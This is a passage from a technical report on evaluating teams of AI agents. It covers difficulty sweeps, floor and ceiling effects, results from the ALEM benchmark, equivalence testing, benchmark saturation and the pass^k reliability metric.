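Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four types of team on six benchmarks, in 260 combinations of model, benchmark and system. The four types were independent agents, agents under a coordinator, agents that debate as equals, and a mixture of the last two. The table gives success rates averaged over models:

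| Benchmark | Single agent | Best type of team | Worst type of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | not given (+57%) |
| Web research | 31.8% | 34.7% | not given (−35%) |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 35.0% | 27.8% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | 51.1% | 44.4% |
| Crafting in Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% | 17.0% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% | not given (−11%) |

The percentages in brackets are changes relative to the single agent. The first three tasks were about equally hard for the single agent, but teams made very large gains on only one of them. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the structure of the tasks. Financial analysis divides into parts that agents can research in parallel. A crafting task is a short sequence of looking up the recipe, placing the materials and crafting the item. The teams split it into unnecessary jobs, such as having one agent check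 an inventory that every agent could see.

Kim and colleagues also report that teams stop helping once the single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. If this is right, teams should compare best with single agents at the hard end of a sweep. Their regression models this effect as an interaction between the single agent's score and the number of agents, with a coefficient of −0.236 (p = 0.004). The evidence weakens when they account for the 260 results coming from only six benchmarks, and they then describe the interaction as a directional pattern, not a confirmed effect. The single agent's score itself remains the most significant term, but its positive coefficient means only that systems score higher on tasks that are easier for one agent.

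The design also mixes the effects of coordination with those of a budget limit. To keep the comparison fair, Kim and colleagues gave teams and single agents the same total computation, so each agent in a team had less. Teams may therefore have done worse on the crafting tasks partly because their agents had too few tokens to reason properly. And because the six benchmarks test different skills, they can't serve as six difficulty levels of one task.

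### Controls that separate the explanations

Each explanation predicts a different response when the researcher changes one thing and holds the rest fixed:

| Explanation | What to change or check | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Harder reasoning for any agent | Give one agent the same divided information at every level | The single agent declines as much as the team |
| Errors accumulating over steps | Vary the number of steps and nothing else | The implied success rate per step stays constant |
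| Limits on turns or tokens | Double the limit on the same instances | Scores on the hard level recover |
| Unsolvable instances | Run a solver on every instance | The solver finds no solution for some |
| Worse coordination | Change only how the agents communicate | The hard level improves more than the easy one |

Experiments with single agents on ARC-AGI-3 show how much such changes can matter. In *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026), raising the reasoning effort of one GPT-5.5 agent reduced its unsolved levels from 36 to 17. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6-sol scored 13.3% on the 25 public games by itself and 85.1% inside NVIDIA's agent software. For *DiG-bench* (2026), researchers rewrote five of the games as text, imitating their logic as closely as they could, and Gemini 3.1 Pro cleared every level. Some of the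 originals' difficulty may therefore lie in reading the grid. A team that failed the original games for any of these reasons could look as if it had failed to coordinate.

The last row of the table is the most direct test of coordination, but few studies run it at several levels. Liu and colleagues added a round of planning before DeepSeek-V3.1's agents exchanged data. The success rate rose from 62.9% to 64.3% on Level I and from 11.5% to 17.8% on Level III. We would expect a larger gain on Level III if coordination is what fails as difficulty rises, but each rate comes from about 60 runs, and a gain of 6 points is only about one standard error. Other benchmarks include similar changes at a single level, such as the added advice in the five-philosopher puzzle and the scattered facts in MAMUBench's clinic scenarios.

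A benchmark's message rules can also cause coordination to fail. Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026), in *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, analyse two ideal reasoners who each hold part of the evidence for a yes-or-no decision. If they can tell each other only which answer they currently prefer, the second reasoner's evidence can stay hidden however long they talk. In one example with three pieces of evidence, they choose the worse answer a quarter of the time. If they exchange exact probabilities instead, they can combine everything they know. Language models in the maze task often gained nothing from stating probabilities, because their estimates were biased. Correcting the bias consistently improved the agents' decisions.

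Davidson and colleagues' set of maze conditions would be complete with one more, in which two agents each have the full map but must still agree on every move. Researchers could then compare one agent with two, and full maps with half-maps, at every maze size. If only the pairs with half-maps decline faster than single agents, the difficulty lies in exchanging information. If the pairs with full maps decline as fast as those with half-maps, the difficulty lies in agreeing on moves.

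## When success does not change with difficulty

A team that scores the same at every difficulty level may be failing at all of them, succeeding at all of them, or truly unaffected by what the designer varied. The experiment may also be too small to show a change. Only a true lack of effect is a finding about the team, and it is the hardest of the four explanations to establish.

### How a flat curve can arise

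Near the floor or the ceiling, even a large increase in difficulty barely moves the success rate. The table shows what happens to three teams when the harder level lowers the log-odds of success by the same amount, 2, for each:

| Team | Easy level | Hard level | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near the ceiling | 99.8% | 98.2% | 1.6 |
| In the middle | 73.1% | 26.9% | 46.2 |
| Near the floor | 1.8% | 0.2% | 1.6 |

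With 20 episodes per level, the team near the floor would most likely record no successes at either level.

A floor can also come from faulty tasks. According to Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, when a strong model fails a task in every one of many attempts, the task is usually broken. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on the CORE-Bench benchmark, then 95% after researchers fixed the grading and the vague task descriptions and ran the model in less restrictive software.

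Small experiments can produce flat curves by chance. In the invented maze results at the start of this report, two copies of model B solved 40% of the 4 by 4 mazes and 40% of the 8 by 8 mazes, with 20 episodes at each size. The observed change is zero, but its 95% interval runs from a 30-point fall to a 30-point rise, so the true success rate could still be much lower on the larger mazes.

In MAMUBench's clinic scenarios, teams of Claude Opus 5 agents succeeded about 70% of the time whether the facts arrived together or in pieces. This is plausibly a case of real insensitivity to difficulty. A 70% success rate is far from both 0% and 100%, and teams of the other four models lost between 15 and 45 points when the facts arrived in pieces, so the change clearly made the task harder for some teams.

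### ALEM's results at each level

ALEM's average score is almost perfectly flat. Tessera and colleagues report these total scores, as percentages of the maximum reward with 95% intervals:

| Team | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18.1 (14.8–21.0) | 18.6 (16.3–21.3) | 15.4 (13.2–17.8) |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.1 (9.2–13.0) | 7.4 (4.9–9.8) | 8.6 (5.9–10.8) |
| Gemma-4-31B | 9.2 (7.6–10.8) | 10.1 (9.0–11.1) | 8.0 (6.7–9.1) |
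| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 5.6 (3.8–7.4) | 4.9 (3.3–6.4) | 7.4 (6.6–8.2) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 4.9 (3.4–6.5) | 6.6 (5.4–7.9) | 7.4 (6.1–8.8) |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 3.5 (1.8–5.3) | 7.7 (6.3–9.1) | 7.3 (6.0–8.6) |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 5.7 (4.1–7.4) | 5.1 (3.1–7.2) | 6.4 (4.8–7.9) |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 6.6 (5.5–7.7) | 6.9 (6.0–7.9) | 6.2 (5.0–7.4) |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 2.9 (1.6–4.2) | 3.3 (2.0–4.6) | 4.0 (2.7–5.2) |
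| Qwen3.5-9B | 4.6 (3.2–5.9) | 3.6 (2.2–4.9) | 3.6 (2.3–4.8) |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 3.3 (2.6–4.1) | 2.7 (2.0–3.3) | 2.7 (2.1–3.3) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.1 (2.2–4.0) | 1.9 (1.3–2.5) | 2.6 (1.8–3.3) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.8 (0.6–1.0) | 0.8 (0.6–0.9) | 0.9 (0.7–1.2) |
| *Average of the 13 models* | 6.1 | 6.1 | 6.2 |
| Trained agents, 100 million steps | 15.1 (14.6–15.6) | 14.2 (13.5–15.0) | 9.4 (8.9–9.9) |
| Trained agents, 1 billion steps | 21.4 (20.9–21.9) | 19.9 (19.5–20.5) | 15.3 (14.9–15.7) |
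| Hand-written program | 31.1 (25.0–36.9) | 28.3 (22.9–32.3) | 11.4 (9.4–13.7) |
| Human team, one session per level | 26.6 | not run | 22.1 |

The trained agents and the program do worse on Hard, so the difficulty setting does affect them. Tessera and colleagues suggest that most language models coordinate too unreliably for the setting to affect them much. Most models get little further than the basic achievements at any difficulty level.

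This floor explanation fits Llama 3.1 8B, which scores below 1% everywhere, but it is less convincing for the better models, because their scores on Hard are not at the floor. When Tessera and colleagues stopped the agents from exchanging messages on Hard, Gemma-4-31B's coordination score fell from 8.8% to 3.8% and Gemini's from 17.5% to 5.3%.

The scoring rule may hide part of the effect of difficulty. Each achievement counts once per episode, however long it took, and an episode can last 10,000 steps. On Hard, an agent has a 10% chance of success each time it attempts a job outside its speciality, but after 22 attempts it has a 90% chance of having succeeded at least once (1 − 0.9²² ≈ 0.90), and it then earns the same reward as an agent that succeeded immediately. A team could therefore work much more slowly on Hard and still get the same score. Recording the step at which a team reaches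 each achievement would show any such slowdown. The rule can't hide the effect completely, though, because the trained agents' scores still fell with difficulty when it was used.

The average also hides changes in opposite directions. Gemini, GPT-5.4 and Gemma-4-31B, the three highest scorers on both Easy and Hard, scored an average of 2.1 points lower on Hard than on Easy, while the other ten models scored an average of 0.75 points higher. Tessera and colleagues also see a clearer decline for Gemini than for most models when they examine the intermediate and advanced achievements separately.

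The largest rise, by Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, is hard to attribute to chance. Its score more than doubled from Easy to Medium, and the gap of 4.2 points is about 3.7 standard errors. The gap would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for all 39 comparisons between levels (three for each of 13 models). Badly formatted replies don't explain the rise, because the software could read a valid action in 85.9% of this model's replies on Easy but only 69.7% on Medium, where it scored highest. One possible reason is that more jobs on Medium need all three agents, which gives the team more chances to earn the achievements for three-agent jobs.

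### Was ALEM large enough to show a decline?

Agents trained for a billion steps scored 29% lower on Hard than on Easy. The evaluation could not reliably detect the same proportional drop in any of the 13 models individually. For Gemini, the drop would be 5.2 points, but the widths of its intervals imply a minimum detectable effect of about 5.5 points. For Gemma-4-31B, the drop would be 2.6 points and the minimum detectable effect is about 2.9. An analysis that paired the levels by world might have been more sensitive.

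The average across the 13 models is much more precise because errors in different models' scores partly cancel. If those errors are independent, the average change from Easy to Hard has a standard error of about 0.3 points, so a fall of 29%, or 1.7 points, would be easy to detect. The models as a group therefore did not decline as the trained agents did, although any one of them may have.

### Base scores, coordination scores and the human team

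ALEM's total score combines two scores that do not necessarily rise and fall together. The *base score* covers ordinary achievements, such as collecting iron and defeating monsters, and contributes 217 of the 376 available reward points. The *coordination score* covers shared jobs and contributes the other 159.

| Team | Base: Easy | Medium | Hard | Coordination: Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
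| Average of the 13 models | 5.7 | 5.5 | 5.6 | 6.6 | 7.0 | 6.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18.1 | 15.1 | 13.8 | 18.0 | 23.4 | 17.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1 | 10.0 | 11.8 | 7.0 | 4.0 | 4.2 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 2.8 | 6.3 | 6.3 | 4.4 | 9.7 | 8.7 |
| Trained agents, 100 million steps | 11.6 | 12.1 | 12.2 | 20.0 | 17.0 | 5.6 |
| Trained agents, 1 billion steps | 21.0 | 20.1 | 13.6 | 22.0 | 19.8 | 17.6 |
| Hand-written program | 27.1 | 25.7 | 7.3 | 36.5 | 31.8 | 17.0 |
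| Human team | 25.3 | not run | 24.4 | 28.3 | not run | 18.9 |

Gemini's total barely changes between Easy and Medium because its base score falls while its coordination score rises. With ten episodes per level, neither change is firmly established. Even the later drop in coordination from 23.4 to 17.5 is only about 2.2 standard errors, which would not be statistically significant after correcting for comparisons among three levels.

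The setting is meant to make coordination harder, yet the agents trained for a billion steps lost more of their base score (35%) than of their coordination score (20%). The program also lost more of its base score (73%) than of its coordination score (53%). Agents with a tenth of the training kept their base score but lost 72% of their coordination score. Which score falls more at the harder level therefore depends on the agent. These rows also have two weaknesses. Tessera and colleagues picked the best learning algorithm for the trained agents separately at each level, so a row may compare different algorithms, and they tuned the program on the same worlds in which they tested it.

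The human team was three of the researchers, who shared a keyboard and could talk freely. They played the same world once on Easy, with a one-hour limit, and once on Hard, with two hours. On Easy, all three characters died after 478 steps. On Hard, the players stopped after 455 steps with everyone alive. One session per level can't show whether people do worse on Hard, especially when the sessions ended so differently, and these players were not typical because they had designed the game. The Hard session does show that a team can reach 22% in under 500 steps, so the game allows higher scores than the language models achieved.

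### How to show that nothing changed

A non-significant difference between two levels is not evidence that they are equal, because a small experiment can miss a real difference. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) explains that *equivalence testing* reverses the burden of proof. The researcher first chooses a margin, the smallest change that would matter in practice. Two one-sided tests (*TOST*) must then rule out changes that large, one for a fall and the other for a rise. Passing both tests at the 5% level is the same as having a 90% confidence interval for the difference that lies entirely inside the margin.

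With a margin of 10 points, the result for model B's maze teams is inconclusive, since the 90% interval extends about 25 points either way. The result for the Opus 5 clinic teams would be within the margin if every planned episode had finished. With 240 episodes per version, the interval would run from a fall of about 8 points to a rise of about 6. That interval applies only to the 12 medical problems in the experiment.

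A change can also be statistically significant but too small to matter. *NOLLI* (2026), a benchmark of generated puzzles in English and Korean, uses a 10-point margin and finds the two languages equivalent for all 12 models that scored above the floor. A paired test detected a difference for four of these models, but the differences were at most 4.8 points.

Researchers can make any result look equivalent by choosing a wide margin after seeing the data, so they need to fix the margin beforehand and justify it. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, examined 16 published claims that a compressed model performs as well as the original and found that none stated a numerical margin in advance. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) compares eight models at the ceiling with a margin of 5 points. It justifies this margin by the 30 to 48 points that separate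 those models from the next group, and it also gives results for margins of 3 and 7 points. In a difficulty sweep, the margin could be a fraction of the drop in a reference policy's success.

Equivalence also takes a lot of data. For a paired comparison in which the true change is zero, the number of tasks needed for 80% power is

n = d × (2.93/m)²

where d is the share of tasks on which the two results differ and m is the margin. With d = 0.32 and m = 0.10, this gives about 275 tasks. Halving the margin to 5 points quadruples the number to about 1,100. (Singh's formula has 2.49 in place of 2.93. The smaller factor gives only 60% power, because the estimate has to stay clear of the margin at both ends. One of Singh's examples requires 2,730 questions by that formula and about 3,780 by this one.)

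ALEM's average would pass the test with a margin of 1 point, as its change from Easy to Hard has a 90% interval of roughly −0.4 to +0.6. Gemini's interval runs from about −5.9 to +0.5, so it would fail with any margin below 6 points. The test is uninformative when scores are already near zero. Llama 3.1 8B scores 0.8% on Easy, so its score cannot fall by a full point, and it would pass without showing any resistance to difficulty.

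### When all levels are too easy

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark *saturated* when the best models have statistically similar scores close to the highest level observed. They call it *stagnated* when the best models' scores are indistinguishable but low, because the scores may separate again as models improve. They analysed 60 text benchmarks and found high or very high saturation in 29.

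That count depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues measure uncertainty. Their index is exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best models divided by the standard error of the gap. To stop huge benchmarks from dominating, they calculate the standard error as if a benchmark with n questions had only √n. If the best model scores 95% and the fifth-best 93% on 500 questions, the index is about 0.92, or very high saturation. With all 500 questions in the formula, it would be about 0.17, or low saturation. When they recalculated the index using the full number of questions, the benchmarks stayed in a similar order, but only 18% of them kept the same category.

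They also found less saturation in benchmarks with more questions, but this partly follows from how the index is defined, because the standard error shrinks as the number of questions grows. Keeping the test questions private made no clear difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks had private questions.

Adding harder levels is the most effective remedy for a saturated sweep. Telling a team with a 95% success rate from one with 99% takes about 280 episodes per team. If a harder level lowers both teams' log-odds equally until they score 30% and 70%, about 22 episodes each are enough. A maze generator can supply such a level with almost no extra work, but for a benchmark of written tasks, someone has to write new ones. In either case, the designer has to check that the new level is solvable and hard for the intended reason. Average scores over the new set of levels are not comparable with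 older averages.

Graded scores help mainly at the floor, where almost every team fails. Anthropic recommends partial credit because an agent that identifies a customer's problem but fails to process the refund has done better than one that fails immediately. At the ceiling, partial credit for distance travelled in a maze adds no information, because every team reaches the goal.

**Time, messages or tokens used** can still distinguish between teams that always succeed. In the philosophers' puzzle, for example, two pieces of advice ended Gemini's deadlocks, but the groups ate more than twice as fast with one as with the other. But efficiency is a different skill from success, and a team that exchanges few messages may be well coordinated or merely careless. Failed episodes are also awkward to include, and if the researcher leaves them out, a team that solves only easy mazes will look fast.

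### The chance that every attempt succeeds

Another remedy is to ask for reliability. *pass^k* (read "pass hat k") is the chance that k attempts at the same task all succeed, while *pass@k* is the chance that at least one of them does. For a team with the same chance of success p on every task, and independent attempts,

pass^k = p^k and pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

At k = 8, success rates of 0.95 and 0.99 become 0.95⁸ ≈ 0.66 and 0.99⁸ ≈ 0.92, so the gap between the two teams grows from 4 percentage points to about 26.

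In practice p is unknown and varies between tasks, so evaluators estimate both quantities from repeat runs. If a team attempts a task m times and succeeds c times, the estimates for that task, which Bjarnason and colleagues average over all tasks, are

pass^k = C(c, k)/C(m, k)

pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k)/C(m, k)

where C counts combinations, as in the earlier formula for independent agents, and C(c, k) is zero if c is less than k. With 9 successes in 10 attempts, the estimate of pass^8 is 9/45 = 0.20. It might seem simpler to calculate 0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43 from the observed rate, but this shortcut is biased. If the true chance is 0.9, then pass^8 is 0.43, and the shortcut gives 0.55 on average over many experiments with ten attempts each. The formula with C gives the right value on average.

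Raising a team's overall success rate to the power k is a different mistake, because it assumes that all tasks are equally hard for the team. Suppose one team has a 95% chance of solving every maze, while another always solves the same 90% of mazes and has an even chance on the rest. Both have an overall success rate of 0.95, but pass^8 is 0.95⁸ ≈ 0.66 for the first team and 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5⁸ ≈ 0.90 for the second.

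Real agents differ in just this way. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, gave single agents 20 attempts at each of 507 business tasks, such as refunds and booking changes:

| Model | pass@1 | pass^20 | pass@1 to the 20th power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% | 0.03% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% | 0.001% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% | 0.0002% |

For nearly half the tasks, Opus 5 succeeded on every attempt. Qwen3.8-27B could solve most tasks occasionally (its pass@20 was 89.4%) but few of them dependably. This difference in reliability may matter more than the average success rate for a team that does the same job every day.

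The formulas also assume that attempts are independent, as *Beyond pass@1* (2026) states in its definition. Attempts that share a cause of failure, such as a server temporarily short of memory, tend to fail together, and the evaluator may then wrongly conclude that a set of tasks is impossible.

pass^k stretches the scale near the ceiling without making an experiment more sensitive. Suppose the teams with success rates of 0.95 and 0.99 attempt 20 mazes eight times each, and every maze is equally hard. The gap in pass^8 is 26 points with a standard error of 12. The ordinary success rate over the same 160 episodes shows a gap of 4 points with a standard error of 1.9. Both gaps are about 2.1 standard errors, so the evidence that the teams differ is equally strong. The reason to report pass^k is an interest in reliability, and it costs at least k runs per task.

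A stricter score can also replace a ceiling effect with a floor effect. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on multi-stage analytical work, pass^3 was zero for 11 of 13 agents in one group of tasks, and the best agent reached only 0.111. In a difficulty sweep, a k that suits the easy level may remove all differences at the hard level.

### Should a saturated level stay in the benchmark?

The case for dropping a level that every team solves is that it uses up episodes and narrows the gap between teams' overall scores. Suppose two teams both score 0.98 on Easy, then 0.80 and 0.60 on Medium, and 0.50 and 0.20 on Hard. Their average gap is 0.25 over the two harder levels and about 0.17 over all three.

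Anthropic argues that once agents pass nearly all of these tasks, developers can move the tasks to a *regression suite*, which they run continuously to check that an agent still handles what it used to. Akhtar and colleagues add that saturation on a valid test may mean that models have mastered the skill. An easy level also helps interpret results on the hard ones. If a team solves all 20 easy mazes and none of the hard ones, it can evidently read the instructions and write moves that the software accepts.

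A regression check needs few episodes if it only has to catch large drops in the success rate. Suppose a team normally succeeds 99% of the time, and the evaluator investigates whenever the team fails at least two of 20 episodes. If the success rate hasn't changed, about 2% of checks will raise a false alarm. Each check has a 61% chance of detecting a drop to 90%, but only a 26% chance of detecting a drop to 95%.

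The two positions are compatible if designers keep the saturated level in the benchmark but run few episodes on it and report it on its own line in the table, outside the average that ranks the teams. Akhtar and colleagues recommend that designers decide when to revise or retire a test while they are still building it. For a sweep, they could plan to move a level out of the average once the best teams all exceed 95% on it, and use the saved episodes for a harder level.
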